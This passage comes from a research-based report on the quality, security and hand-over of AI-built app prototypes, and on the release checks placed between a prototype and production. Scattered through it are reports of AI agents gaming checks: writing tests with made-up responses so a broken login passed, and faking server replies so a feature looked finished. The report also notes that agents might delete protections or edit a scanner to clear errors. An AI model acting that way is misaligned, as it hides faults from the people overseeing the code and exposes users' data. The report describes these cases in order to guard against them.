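| Lovable | 5,700 | 0% | 63 hours |
| v0 | 9,200 | 7% at most | 16 hours |
| Replit | 16,100 | about 60% | 28 hours |

Duplication matters because a programmer who corrects a mistake in one copy may not know about the others. Lovable avoided duplication but had the longest estimated repair time, mainly because it often used functions that their makers had marked as outdated. Three applications per tool are too few to rank the tools. SonarQube estimated under four hours of repairs for one of Lovable's applications and about 30 hours for each of the other two. These estimates are also rough. Da Mota and Gama cite earlier research in which developers fixed only 13% of the issues SonarQube reported, which suggests that many of the issues don't matter much.

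Waseem and colleagues describe how duplication caused failures in one of their own prototypes. Their AI tool created a second copy of a database file with slightly different function names. The application used only one copy, but the tool later wrote new code that relied on the other, and parts of the application failed without any error message. In another of their prototypes, the login was broken but all its tests passed, because the AI had written the tests to use made-up responses instead of the real login. Both examples come from the team's own work, so they can't show how common such faults are.

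Prototypes usually grow one request at a time. Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*, tested what this does to the code. They gave 15 models 36 programming problems, each divided into between three and eight steps. At every step the agent received a new requirement and had to extend the code it had already written. They took two measurements:

- Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or needlessly wordy.
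- Erosion is the extent to which a program's complexity is concentrated in a few complicated functions (a function is a named block of code that does one job).

They measured erosion as the share of a program's total "mass" that is in functions with a complexity above 10. A function's mass is its complexity, roughly the number of different paths through it, multiplied by the square root of its number of lines. For example, a function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines has a mass of 20 × √100 = 200. Ten functions with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines each have a mass of 4 × √25 = 20, or 200 together. A program made up of these 11 functions has an erosion of 200 ÷ 400, or 50%.

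| | AI agents | 473 open-source projects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average verbosity | 44% | 19% |
| Average erosion | 68% | 34% |

Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' runs, and verbosity during 75.5%. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 expanded a program's main function from 38 lines to 240 by adding each new option to it instead of writing separate functions. Agents told to avoid sloppy code started with cleaner code, but it generally still got worse at about the same rate.

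The 114 small hobby projects among the open-source projects scored about the same as the famous ones, so the gap isn't just due to the care that popular projects receive. But the agents worked without human guidance, and the newest models tested, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, are no longer the latest. The result is most relevant to builders who keep adding features and never ask the agents to reorganise the code.

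Established projects have people who can clean up faulty code. *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (Liu, Widyasari et al., 2026) examined 302,600 AI-signed commits in 6,299 projects with at least 100 GitHub stars. Automated tools found 484,366 new issues, 89.3% of which only made the code harder to maintain. AI commits removed slightly more of these maintenance issues than they added, but they introduced about 1.5 times as many security issues as they fixed.

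Liu and colleagues checked the latest version of each project and found that about 23% of all the issues were still there. The figure was about the same for issues more than nine months old, so they don't get fixed just because time passes. A hand check suggested that around 14% of the reported issues were false alarms. An abandoned prototype probably keeps a larger share of its faults, since nobody is working on it.

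It is still unclear how much extra work these faults cause. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (2026) notes that studies typically infer maintainability from the code itself and don't measure the effort that later changes take. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) comes closer to measuring that effort. It estimates that adopting Cursor made projects' code about 9% more complex than that of comparable projects, and that complexity slows later work. It also estimates that complexity would have to roughly triple to cancel out the speed gained from Cursor, so a 9% increase would offset only a small part of that gain. But these were existing projects with programmers in charge, and a prototype whose code nobody reads could become complex much faster.

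### Deployment, logs and recovery

A program that works on its builder's computer may fail on a server. Khalid, Asif and colleagues (2026), in *ProdPilot*, checked 499 public GitHub projects against 50 rules for production readiness. The rules include keeping passwords out of the code and providing a page that shows whether the service is running. The average project broke 14.8 rules, and every project broke at least one that the researchers considered critical. When they deployed the projects to a hosting service, only 95 of 498 started up and responded.

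Khalid and colleagues selected projects by licence and programming tools, not by who wrote the code, so some of the projects they call AI-generated may be entirely human-written. Their results therefore show how unprepared ordinary public projects are, and suggest that the 91% in the security audit might look less unusual beside a comparison group of human-written applications. Some projects may also have failed to start only because they needed a database or key that the researchers didn't have.

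When a live application fails, its owner needs logs, which are records of what the software did. *Can Large Language Models Generate Observability-Aware Code?* (2026) tested whether coding agents can add useful logging by removing the logging and monitoring from existing software and asking agents to restore it. The agents restored only part of it, and were much better at choosing where to record something than what to record. A log might show that a payment failed, but not which payment or why. In the security audit, 28.5% of the applications had flaws in their security logging, so their owners might not be able to tell whether anyone had exploited the other flaws.

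There is even less evidence on scaling and recovery. Waseem and colleagues say that vibe-coded systems often fail under heavy use because of missing components or inconsistent settings, but they give no measurements. None of these studies reports testing whether an application's deleted data could be restored, so they don't show how many AI-built applications could recover from an accident like SaaStr's.

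## What happens when a prototype is handed to an engineering team?

Engineers who take over an AI-built prototype can rebuild it, harden its code or merge parts of it into an existing product. The choice depends mainly on whether people already rely on the prototype and whether anyone can explain how it should behave. Most of the evidence on handoffs comes from companies describing their own work. Two controlled experiments help explain why handoffs are difficult, though neither tested the handoff of a whole prototype.

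| Choice | What the team keeps | What it has to learn again | When it is the better choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rebuild, using the prototype as a specification | The screens and how they respond | Every rule the screens don't show, and the small habits users have formed | The code is hard to follow, few people use it yet, or the new version has to fit an existing product |
| Harden the existing code | The code, the data and the features people use | How the code works and what it lacks | People already depend on it and the code is readable |
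| Merge it in pieces | The parts that are worth having | How each part affects the rest of the product | The prototype extends an existing product and its parts can be separated |

### Rebuilding from the prototype

A designer at the software company Cogna used to draw pages in a design tool and leave the programming to the developers. Building experiments directly in the product then became much faster, but the designer's code wasn't good enough to merge, and the developers were confused about what the pull requests were for. The designer now calls them "design PRs". Their code shows how a feature should look and behave, and nobody expects to ship it.

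A working prototype can be a better specification than a document. Engineering manager Anton Zaides notes in *When non-devs open PRs* (mid-2026) that product managers often write down one thing and change their minds once they use the feature. If a product manager has already built a version, the engineers can open it and see exactly what the product manager wants.

A prototype used as a specification omits whatever its screens don't show, such as who may see each customer's orders. An engineer who rebuilds the orders page has a chance to ask about access, but if the engineer instead has an agent make a cleaner copy of the old code, the copy may well omit the same access rules.

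### Hardening at Thoughtworks

The best account of a team scaling up a prototype is in *The VibeSec Reckoning* (Koul, Moss and colleagues, 2026), from the software consultancy Thoughtworks. A member of the marketing department with no technical background had used Gemini, Replit and Claude to build a tool for assembling videos in the company's style, and Thoughtworks wanted its 10,000 employees to be able to use it. The marketing department's own AI engineers took on scaling it up. They had to stop work twice because the AI had proposed something dangerous.

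The first problem was where to keep the files. The AI recommended making the storage public, or opening it to anyone with the link. When the team objected, the AI replied that every company does this. It offered a secure alternative only after the team firmly refused. Public storage could have exposed unreleased brand material and data about the company's audiences.

The second problem involved a service account, which is used by a program instead of a person. The proposed code would have given this account a role called Access Token Creator, letting it issue itself temporary passes to databases and other resources unrelated to videos. An attacker who took over the account could have moved through the company's whole cloud workspace. The team noticed the problem before running the code.

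Koul and colleagues say that in both cases a person caught the problem by asking the right question. They don't record the wording, but they advise builders to stop and ask why whenever a tool wants to make something public or give an account a broad role. A builder can ask this without reading code, but has to notice the suggestion among many others and keep questioning it when the AI answers confidently.

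The team then wrote its security rules into the agents' instructions, backed them with automated checks, and released the tool to 150 of the 10,000 employees it was meant for during a marketing hackathon. Koul and colleagues call the result production-ready, but they don't report an audit of the finished code or say how much of the original code survived.

Both dangerous suggestions came up while engineers were preparing the prototype for wider use. This work tends to involve storage, accounts and permissions, where a bad suggestion does the most damage, so a team that uses an AI agent for it can add serious faults as well as remove them.

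### Merging in pieces

When a prototype extends an existing product, engineers can accept the useful parts and leave the rest. Atlassian, which makes project-management software, advises its designers to remove unused code first, change as few files as possible and always open a pull request, so that engineers can check the code before merging it.

Zaides describes what happened without such preparation. He gave a designer access to the codebase with little guidance, and received a 10,000-line pull request. It mixed wording and styling changes with a large new feature that needed server work. Claude had faked all the server's responses so that the feature appeared to work, and the designer didn't realise this was a problem. The wording changes alone would have been easy to review and merge, but the feature was a prototype, and an engineer would have had to build the server part from scratch.

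A team can therefore merge the wording from a submission and rebuild the feature. But someone has to separate the wording from the feature, and a builder who doesn't know which parts are fake can't do it.

### What doesn't come with the code

Engineers who receive a prototype can see what the code does, but often not why. Suppose the swimming club parent hands the attendance page to an engineer. The notes field looks optional, and nothing in the code shows that coaches use it to check for asthma and allergies. While tidying the page, the engineer might remove the field or hide it behind an extra click.

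The prompts might supply some of these reasons because, as Cito and Bork point out, prompts implicitly record what the builder wanted. But the engineers often can't see them, and reading a long history of requests takes time and can lead to mistakes. This is harder when several people and agents have contributed, because each fragment may come from a conversation that the other contributors never saw.

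Knowledge of a prototype's gaps also gets lost unless someone passes it on. The product manager whom Li and colleagues interviewed could have warned an engineer about the missing security checks, but many builders don't know what is missing. Engineers should still ask which features the builder faked, which accounts and keys the prototype uses, and who has started to rely on it, because a non-programmer can usually answer at least the last question.

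### How hard is it to extend someone else's AI-assisted code?

Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025), in *Echoes of AI*, ran the closest experiment to a handoff. It had 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers, and two phases:

1. Developers added a feature to a web application for finding recipes. Of the 76 working solutions, 39 came from people who used an AI assistant and 37 from people who didn't.
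2. Another 75 developers each received one of these solutions at random and extended it without AI.

The second group took a median of 136 minutes to extend the AI-assisted code and 173 minutes to extend the other code. Individual times varied so much that this 37-minute difference could easily be chance (p = 0.56). The plausible range for the AI-assisted code runs from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower. The quality of the extended code did not differ significantly either.

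This is some evidence against the idea that AI help makes code much harder for the next person to work with, but it can't rule out a moderate effect. Borg and colleagues had planned for 128 people in the second phase but had 75, which gave them only about a 17% chance of detecting a small effect.

The result also applies more to code written by programmers than to vibe-coded prototypes. The first phase took place mostly in late 2024, with tools such as GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT and Cursor, and nobody handed the whole task to an autonomous agent. The researchers excluded solutions that failed the acceptance tests, so everyone in the second phase started from working code.

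The amount of code may matter more than whether a person or an AI wrote it. Four of the AI-assisted developers added more than 2,000 lines each, one of them 10,788, while no developer working without AI added more than 660. Duplicated code was introduced in 23% of the AI-assisted solutions and 11% of the others. An engineer can understand a few hundred added lines in an afternoon, but a typical prototype has thousands, and possibly nobody has read any of them.

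### How well do builders understand the code?

The builder is the obvious person to explain a prototype, but even an experienced programmer may know little about the code. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this in a randomised trial at Anthropic. They gave 52 developers, more than half of whom had at least seven years' experience, two short tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once that none of them had used before. Half could use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

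Those who had the assistant scored 4.15 points lower on average on the 27-point quiz, a gap the paper reports as 17%, and weren't significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, probably because the people without AI had run into more errors and fixed them on their own. At handoff, an engineer would want the builder to pass on this kind of knowledge about errors.

Shen and Tamkin also watched recordings of the sessions and sorted the participants by how they had used the assistant.

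| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average quiz score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It wrote all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| They asked questions at first, then it wrote the code | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| It repeatedly fixed or checked their code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
| They asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
| They asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
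| It wrote code, then they asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |

These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so better learners may simply have asked better questions. But the last row suggests a quick step before a handoff. A builder could ask the AI to explain each part of the prototype, then explain it to the engineers in their own words. The two people in that row took less than five minutes longer than the ones who only had the assistant write code.

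The quiz tested knowledge of a library, so it doesn't directly measure whether builders understand their own applications. A shop owner may know how her booking rules should work without knowing where the code applies them. Shen and Tamkin expect the loss of knowledge to be greater with coding agents than with a chat assistant, because people have less to think about when they work with an agent. The receiving engineers face the same risk. They may harden the application quickly with an agent and still be unable to repair it when it fails.

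### Recovering the missing rules

Cito and Bork propose tools that would extract some of this lost knowledge from the code itself as software models, which are simplified descriptions of a program. A data model shows what the application stores and how the items relate, a behavioural model shows the order in which things happen, and a constraint model lists the rules that must always hold.

In their example of a subscription service with a payment check that attackers can avoid, the service passes customers' requests to an outside AI service and pays for each one. The proposed process would go like this:

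1. A tool traces a request through the code, from login to subscription check to the call to the outside service, and links each step to the code behind it.
2. The trace shows that the call can happen before the server has checked the subscription, or that the check runs only in the browser.
3. The tool suggests a rule. Before every outside call, the server must check the subscription, and it must record the use against the customer who is logged in.
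4. The creator, or an official company policy, confirms that this is what "paid access" should mean.
5. The rule becomes a test. If the code breaks it, the tool points to the faulty step and asks an agent to repair it, then repeats the analysis on the new code.

The fourth step is essential because code can show what a program does but not what its owner wanted. The service might offer free requests on purpose, in which case it is right to have no payment check. Cito and Bork therefore keep observed behaviour separate from guesses about intent. The most useful feature of the proposal may be that a founder who can't read code can still answer whether people who haven't paid should be able to use the service.

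This is still a proposal, and nobody has shown that it would find faults in real prototypes. Cito and Bork acknowledge that a tidy model can make an accident look like a deliberate design and so hide a defect. Rules that have left no trace in the code may also be harder to suggest. A check that runs in the wrong place strongly suggests that somebody wanted it, but the swimming club's database has no access rule at all, so the tool would have to guess that children's medical notes should be private.

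### Who owns code from people who aren't engineers?

At some companies, designers and product managers now submit changes to the main product. Alan's *Everyone can build*, published in November 2025, reports that non-engineers at the French health insurer shipped 283 pull requests, beginning with small changes to text and layout. By June 2026, 8–10% of product managers and designers using Linear, a tool for tracking software work, had attached a pull request to a task assigned to them, up from 1–3% a year earlier. The Linear figures were published by Zaides, whose newsletter Linear sponsors.

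Kuosmanen's *Our Entire Company Ships Code Now* describes in more detail how epilot, which makes software for energy companies, opened all 219 of its code repositories to the whole company in February 2026. Over 60 days, epilot merged 629 pull requests, of which 40 (about 6%) came from 11 non-engineers. One product manager built a feature he had specified three months earlier. Native speakers made 116 improvements to the German text.

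A few weeks into the programme, a non-engineer bypassed the automated checks and put code into production without review. The code did no damage, and the company then changed its permissions so that non-engineers and agents can propose changes but only engineers can merge them. Kuosmanen presents the programme as a clear success in an article that is also a job advertisement, but he gives no figures for the time engineers spent on reviews or the faults that reached customers.

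His rule for responsibility is "You trigger the agent, you own the output." This gives people a reason to test what they submit, but it leaves open who repairs the feature when it breaks at night. Someone in customer support who asked Claude for a new table probably can't repair it.

Zaides is more open about this problem and says he hasn't solved it. His whole team is responsible for failures, but in practice the responsibility has fallen to him. In the one incident so far, he missed in review that a pull request changed something it shouldn't have. He then spotted the fault in the monitoring and fixed it himself.

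Getting the code reviewed was difficult too. At first the designer posted pull requests in a chat channel for any willing engineer to review, and most went unread. Zaides now pairs each non-engineer with one engineer who is responsible for their submissions. He thinks non-engineers should change only wording, visual details that involve no logic, and the prompts given to AI features, though nothing enforces these limits automatically. He adds that engineers spend a lot of time on teaching and review while the non-engineers get the praise.

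Two product managers at his company went much further and learned to produce reasonable code, but eventually decided it was a poor use of their time. A user researcher at the company, who had no coding experience, built a page to test a new way of selling a product. Zaides connected it to the login system and checked the pull requests. The researcher ran the test, then led the decision to drop the idea. Nobody had to maintain the page, so there was no urgent need to decide who owned it.

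Code kept after the prototype stage needs an owner who can repair it. A company can make the prototype's builder responsible for saying what a feature should do, but before merging the code, it should name an engineer to maintain it. Alan's article doesn't identify who maintains the 283 changes it reports.

### Does cheap rewriting make prototypes disposable again?

Brooks advised teams to plan to throw the first version away, but many kept it because a second version cost so much. AI may have changed that. The main example is Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how its creator, Jarred Sumner, moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that had been crashing Bun.

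In May 2026, Sumner used up to 64 copies of Claude at once to translate 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. At public prices, the computing would have cost about $165,000. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes Claude, so the company benefits from a good result.

The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto argued in May 2026 that Bun could now move to almost any language within a week or two (quoted in Willison, 2026). He concluded that a project could drop even Rust once the language stopped being useful.

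If the cost of rewriting scaled with length, at about 31 cents a line, the median application in Deng and colleagues' collection would cost around $2,500 to rewrite. Reading it carefully once would cost $2,100 to $4,100 at $100 an hour. The comparison is crude, since a small application might need far less debugging per line than Bun, and the rewriting figure leaves out the engineer's time. But it suggests that replacing a prototype's code may now cost no more than reading it.

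However, Sumner's project had advantages that most prototypes lack. He knew exactly what the new version should do, because the old one already did it. He spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns into Rust, then tried the method on three of the 1,448 files. Two AI reviewers checked each translated file against the original. He also had a test suite that makes over a million checks and doesn't depend on the language Bun is written in. He merged the new version only after it passed every test on all six supported platforms.

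In *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Gergely says that repeating the rewrite requires a motivated engineer who knows the code well, a very strong set of tests, and money to spend on computing. A small prototype needs little money, but it often has no such engineer and few useful tests.

Even Bun's tests didn't catch everything. Kelley (2026), in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, asks why tests that had missed so many bugs in the Zig version should be trusted to check a million new lines that no human had reviewed. Kelley created Zig and had fallen out with Sumner, but the objection is fair. The new version had 19 known regressions, or things that had stopped working, all since fixed. In one, the translation put a necessary step inside a check that Rust removes from released programs, so the feature worked in developers' test versions and failed for users.

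Besides relying on the tests, Sumner read much of the code himself and compared it with the original. The team later added security reviews and continuous automated testing. Claude Code has run on the new version since June 2026, and Sumner reports that hardly anyone noticed the change.

The more serious problem for prototypes is that a faithful translation preserves mistakes. At least one counting error in Bun's Zig code carried over to the Rust version. If an agent translated the swimming club's page faithfully, the new version would expose the same medical notes and still pass any test based on what the old page did.

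Because rewriting code takes little effort, a team can practically discard a prototype's code, provided that someone first works out what the code should have done. The engineers and the builder could write down the rules together, such as "a parent can see only their own child's record", and turn each one into a test. Running those tests on the prototype would show which rules it breaks. Hardening may be enough if it breaks only a few. If it breaks most of them, an agent can build a new version against the same tests, and the engineers can move the real data across once it passes.

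## Which checks should stand between prototype and production, and do they work?

Before a prototype holds real data, it should have to pass automated checks that its coding agent can't switch off, and a named person should decide whether to move it to production. Telling the agent to write safer code also helps. In the best experiment so far, the most effective instructions more than halved how often known security flaws came back, but no instructions prevented all of them. Few studies have tested the other controls, so the case for them rests mostly on how they work and on what has gone wrong without them.

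### Do better instructions produce safer code?

After their audit of live applications, Deng and colleagues ran a replay experiment to find out when an agent repeats a past mistake. They chose 70 of the flaws they had found, covering every failure mode except hallucination, which is hard to reproduce. For each flaw, they did the following:

1. They restored the project to its state before the flaw appeared.
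2. They asked a coding agent for the same feature again, without mentioning the security problem.
3. They examined the new code by hand to see whether the same flaw, or a similar one, had returned.

They repeated this three times under each of eight configurations, for a total of 1,680 runs (70 × 8 × 3). The baseline was GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-range OpenAI model, with the default harness and a short request like one a non-expert might type. The other seven configurations each changed one thing from the baseline.

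| Change from the baseline | Runs in which the flaw returned, out of 210 | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54 | 25.7% |
| The request asked for code that was ready for production | 23 | 11.0% |
| The harness included security-hardening instructions | 25 | 11.9% |
| The request asked for well-structured code | 48 | 22.9% |
| The request told the agent to review its changes | 50 | 23.8% |
| Stronger model (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 55 | 26.2% |
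| Weaker model (GPT-5.6 Luna) | 83 | 39.5% |
| The request gave detailed technical instructions | 96 | 45.7% |

Asking for production-ready code takes only a few words, and it worked about as well as the security instructions. The agent could evidently write safer code than it did by default. But someone trying out an idea has little reason to ask for production quality. The agent in the experiment also received this request while it was writing the feature, so the result doesn't show whether asking later would remove flaws from a finished prototype.

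The detailed technical request did the most harm, raising the rate of all seven failure modes. From the agents' records of their work, Deng and colleagues concluded that detailed instructions made the agents follow the request more literally and rely less on their own judgement about security. For example, if a builder copies a tutorial's instruction to keep login tokens in the browser's storage, an agent that might have chosen a safer place will probably comply. The researchers wrote the requests themselves, and a detailed request from an experienced security engineer could well have the opposite effect. Deng and colleagues advise builders to leave out technical details they don't fully understand.

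The two most effective changes had different weaknesses. The security instructions helped agents apply a protection everywhere it was needed, but didn't help with tasks the agent had put off and forgotten. The production request cut the rate at which flaws returned from 24.2% to 6.1% when the security rule was unstated. However, when an instruction was unsafe, the flaw returned in 3 of 12 runs, compared with 1 of 12 at baseline. These numbers are small, but they suggest that asking for production quality doesn't make an agent overrule a bad instruction. Nobody tested the two changes together.

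In 90 of the 434 runs where the flaw returned, the agent explicitly identified the risk but still produced the insecure code, often with a warning or a comment instead of a fix. Deng and colleagues therefore want harnesses to stop an agent from finishing while a risk it has identified is unresolved. That seems worth doing, but it would have caught at most about a fifth of these failures, because in the other 344 runs the agent never acknowledged the risk.

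The results also differed among three identical runs for 22% of the combinations of flaw and configuration. A builder who gets secure code once can't assume that the agent will write it securely the next time it changes that feature.

The 25.7% figure isn't the rate for ordinary requests, because an agent had already introduced each of these flaws once. The researchers looked only for the original flaw, and a run that avoided it may have added a different one. They also don't report whether the new features worked, which matters because Zhao and colleagues found that security warnings made agents produce fewer working features. Newer OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, may respond differently.

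### Rules for the agent and checks on its code

Koul and colleagues use a distinction from Birgitta Böckeler, another Thoughtworks engineer, to explain why instructions aren't enough. Guides steer an agent before it acts, and sensors examine the code afterwards. Either can be computational, where an ordinary program applies a fixed rule, or inferential, where an AI model makes a judgement. A written security policy for the agent is an inferential guide. A program that searches the finished code for passwords is a computational sensor, and it gives the same answer every time.

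After its two near misses with the video tool, the Thoughtworks team put its security rules in a file that loads at the start of every coding session. The rules tell the agent to give each account as little access as possible, keep passwords out of the code and use only well-established software packages. The agent should refuse a request that breaks a rule and explain why. But Koul and colleagues warn that such a rule can fail as soon as a user pushes back or rephrases the request. They compare the rule to asking a programmer to write tests, which is weaker than using a build tool that rejects code with too few tests.

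Koul and colleagues want automated checks to block a release if the code contains a password or a known weakness, or if its hosting settings are unsafe. Deng and colleagues would also check that the builder has replaced default passwords and kept secret files out of the project's shared history. These checks suit automation because each has a clear right answer, and a builder can see that one has failed without understanding the code. Koul and colleagues give no figures for how many faults their checks catch.

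An automated check enforces only the rule written into it. A review of 266 sources by Siddeeq and colleagues lists four evaluations in which automated checks failed or left the problem in place. In the first, a code analyser missed a fault that made a program call itself repeatedly. In the second, a single scanner gave a misleading picture of a project's security. In the third, AI-generated tests made repairs worse. In the fourth, code passed all its functional tests but still had security problems.

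Koul and colleagues also recommend that an agent keep correcting its code until the scanner passes it. This could save a lot of human effort, but an agent trying to clear an error may remove a protection, as some did in the audited applications. It could also edit the check. The checks should therefore run somewhere the agent has no permission to change, and a person should approve any exception.

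These checks also need to run on every release, including small ones. Waseem and colleagues describe a case in which the AI rewrote one of several connected services and changed how it recognised logged-in users. The other services then began refusing people who should have had access. If the rewrite had instead let in people who should not have had access, the error might have gone unnoticed.

### Limiting the damage

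Some controls work even if the code is bad, such as the separate live database that Replit introduced after SaaStr's accident. But the separation depends on permissions, because an agent with a password to the live database can still reach it.

Private-by-default templates address the most common accident, unintentional publishing. Koul and colleagues suggest starting every project from a template with a working login, private file storage, a safe place for passwords and a scanner for outdated packages. A builder who changes nothing then gets the safe settings. But a template controls only the starting point. In the Thoughtworks case, the AI recommended making storage public, and accepting that advice would undo the template's protection. A company can prevent this by requiring separate approval to make anything public.

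### Scanners built into app builders

App builders are well placed to check prototypes because every application passes through their systems before it goes online. A scanner that runs when someone presses publish could reach people who have never heard of code review. How much it protects them depends on what it tests. Lovable's April 2025 scan passed any database that had access rules, even if the rules let everyone in.

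A more useful scanner would try to break the rules. It could create two test accounts, save a record with one and request it with the other, then repeat the request without logging in. Matt Palmer and Kody Low's 2025 script did part of this from outside, and an app builder could do it more thoroughly because it has access to the database's structure.

Even this scanner couldn't determine which tables the builder intended to make public. For example, anyone should be able to read a list of public events, but not a list of the people attending. The app-building tool could ask the builder in plain words whether strangers should be able to read each table, then test the application against the answers.

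False alarms are a problem too, as they were with the AI auditors that examined the live applications. If a scanner blocked publication for every suspected fault, builders would often have to deal with problems that don't exist and would soon look for a way around it. It makes more sense to block publication when a test has retrieved private data, and to show weaker findings as warnings. A warning alone is a poor response to a confirmed exposure, because it lets someone who may not understand the problem decide whether to publish.

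### Human approval and Amazon's response to outages

Human approval is useful for decisions that depend on purpose, such as whether a company should hold certain data. It also makes somebody responsible. But it doesn't ensure that anyone reads the code, and it may become less reliable the more often people are asked for it. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, reports that Amazon's top security engineer considers routine human approval of AI's actions a broken model, because people are inconsistent and repetition wears them down.

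A few months earlier, Amazon had added human approval to some of its most important systems. On 2 March 2026, its websites showed wrong delivery times at checkout, and the company lost about 120,000 orders. It lost another 6.3 million orders in an outage on 5 March. NDTV, relaying Business Insider's report on internal documents, attributes the 5 March outage to a change that went live without the formal documentation and approval process.

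Amazon responded with a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 systems that directly affect customers. According to NDTV, engineers had to get two people to review each change, record it in an approval tool and pass automated checks based on the company's central reliability rules. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge, said the aim was to add "controlled friction" to the most important parts of the shop.

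AI's part in the outages is disputed. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that an internal document named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that the reference disappeared before the meeting where managers discussed it. Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and none involved AI-written code. In the incident involving AI tools, an engineer followed bad advice that a tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The company blamed its own systems for letting one person's error spread so far.

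Amazon also denied that engineers who use AI tools faced new approval requirements. This is consistent with Canadian Occupational Safety's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, which describes the reset as applying to particular systems, so a change to the checkout could need two reviewers whether a person or an AI wrote it. Michels and colleagues say Amazon blamed the March outages on misconfigured access controls, but GeekWire reports that Amazon gave that explanation for a separate disruption to its cloud service in December 2025.

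One advantage of choosing which changes to check by the system they affect is that nobody has to establish who wrote the code. Some open-source projects do base rules on authorship. Michels and colleagues report that the Linux kernel project requires contributors to label AI-assisted work, and that the Rust project has banned "vibecoded" contributions. Such rules can spare volunteers from reading careless submissions, but they depend on contributors being honest and don't identify which changes could do the most damage.

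Briefly's *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'* reports that some of Amazon's earlier failures occurred where a requirement for two people to authorise changes was missing or bypassed. A deployment system that refuses any change without two recorded approvals would enforce this requirement better than a written policy. The press reports date from the beginning of the reset, so they can't show whether it reduced outages.

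### Should every prototype face the same checks?

A uniform gate is simple because nobody has to argue about whether a project is risky. It also stops teams from avoiding the checks by calling a customer database an experiment. But if the gate includes careful human review, it quickly takes up too much of reviewers' time.

Suppose a company's employees make 200 prototypes a month, each about as long as the median application in Deng and colleagues' collection. If a careful reading of each takes 21 hours, reviewing all of them would take 4,200 hours, or the full-time work of about 26 people. If only ten will hold personal data or serve many people, reviewing just those would take 210 hours, which two people could manage.

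The danger of risk tiers is that someone puts a prototype in the wrong one. Waseem and colleagues list internal tools among the best uses of vibe coding, alongside mock-ups and early experiments. That is reasonable for a tool that converts file names, but less so for one that holds every employee's salary. A prototype's risk can also rise without any change to its code, as it did at the swimming club.

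A sensible compromise is to run automated checks on every prototype and reserve human review for those that could do serious harm. Which prototypes need human review should depend on facts that software can monitor, such as how many people log in, whether strangers can reach the prototype, whether it stores email addresses, and whether it can send messages or spend money. The system can then trigger another review when one of these changes, even if the builder doesn't notice.

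### A sign-up tool that spreads through a company

In a hypothetical example, an office manager at a company with 800 employees uses an app builder to make a page where colleagues can sign up for first-aid courses. The page will store their names and email addresses.

| Who uses it | Checks before this step | Who decides | What sends it back or retires it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The office manager, with invented names | Private page, spending limit, scan for exposed keys | The office manager | Deleted after 30 days unless she renews it |
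| Her department of 30, with real names | Company login, access test with a second account, separate live database | The head of department | A failed access test; deleted when the course ends if nobody else needs it |
| All 800 employees | An engineer's review of the risky code, a trial recovery from backup, useful logs | The head of HR, with the engineer who will maintain it | A serious fault, no engineer to maintain it, or a better replacement |

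The office manager can take the first step alone because a mistake would expose only invented names. The move to her department matters more because it puts real people's details in the database, which makes the page a production system.

The access test needs a precise rule. Waseem and colleagues suggest writing requirements as short scenarios that state who does what, under which conditions, which part of the system it affects, and what measurable result should follow. Their own example concerns the speed of a search page, but the format works for privacy too:

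- **Who:** an employee who isn't organising the course.
- **Action:** asks the server for the full list of sign-ups.
- **Conditions:** the live application, with the employee logged in.
- **Part affected:** the table of names and email addresses.
- **Required response:** the server refuses.
- **Measure:** the employee receives nobody else's details.

Suppose the test retrieves all 30 email addresses. The department head can see that the page isn't ready without understanding databases, and the page goes back to using invented names. The office manager asks the agent for a production-ready repair, and the company's system repeats the test. The system also checks that the course organiser can still see the list, because an agent could pass the privacy test by blocking everyone.

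Other departments then ask to join. The page has about 4,000 lines of code, of which 400 handle logins, the database and email. An engineer reads those 400 lines in one to two hours, at 200 to 400 lines an hour, and finds that any employee can send a reminder to everyone on the list. The engineer asks for the reminder button to be limited to organisers, and also deletes a test copy of the database and restores it from a backup. If nobody in engineering agrees to maintain the page, it should stay within the department, because otherwise 800 people would depend on something that only the office manager can try to repair.

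Six months later, a trainer wants to add a field for health conditions. The number of users stays the same, but a leak would now do more harm, so the page should go through the last step again. The head of HR might decide that people can tell the trainer in person instead. That would be better than any access rule, because the company would have no medical details that could leak.

Eventually the company's HR software gains its own course booking feature. The engineer moves any records that people still need, cancels the page's keys, deletes the database and takes the page offline. Abandoning the page would leave the data exposed to any fault discovered later. The numbers in this example are judgements, and a company could reasonably choose others. It matters more that each step has someone who can say no, and a result that would make them do so.

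### When builders avoid the checks

Critics of release gates reasonably object that people will go around them. An employee who can build a page in an afternoon won't want to wait three weeks for permission to share it, and may publish it from a personal account where the company can't see it. At epilot, a non-engineer bypassed the automated checks within weeks of getting access to the code. Even at Amazon, engineers appear to have skipped the approval process for important systems.

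The best answer is to make the approved route easier than the alternatives. If a company's template already provides a login, hosting and a database, the builder has less work than on an outside site. Koul and colleagues make a similar case for secure templates, reasoning that people take shortcuts when they have a deadline. Checks on low-risk prototypes should take minutes and give a plain explanation of any failure. When a human has to decide, the company should promise an answer within a few days.

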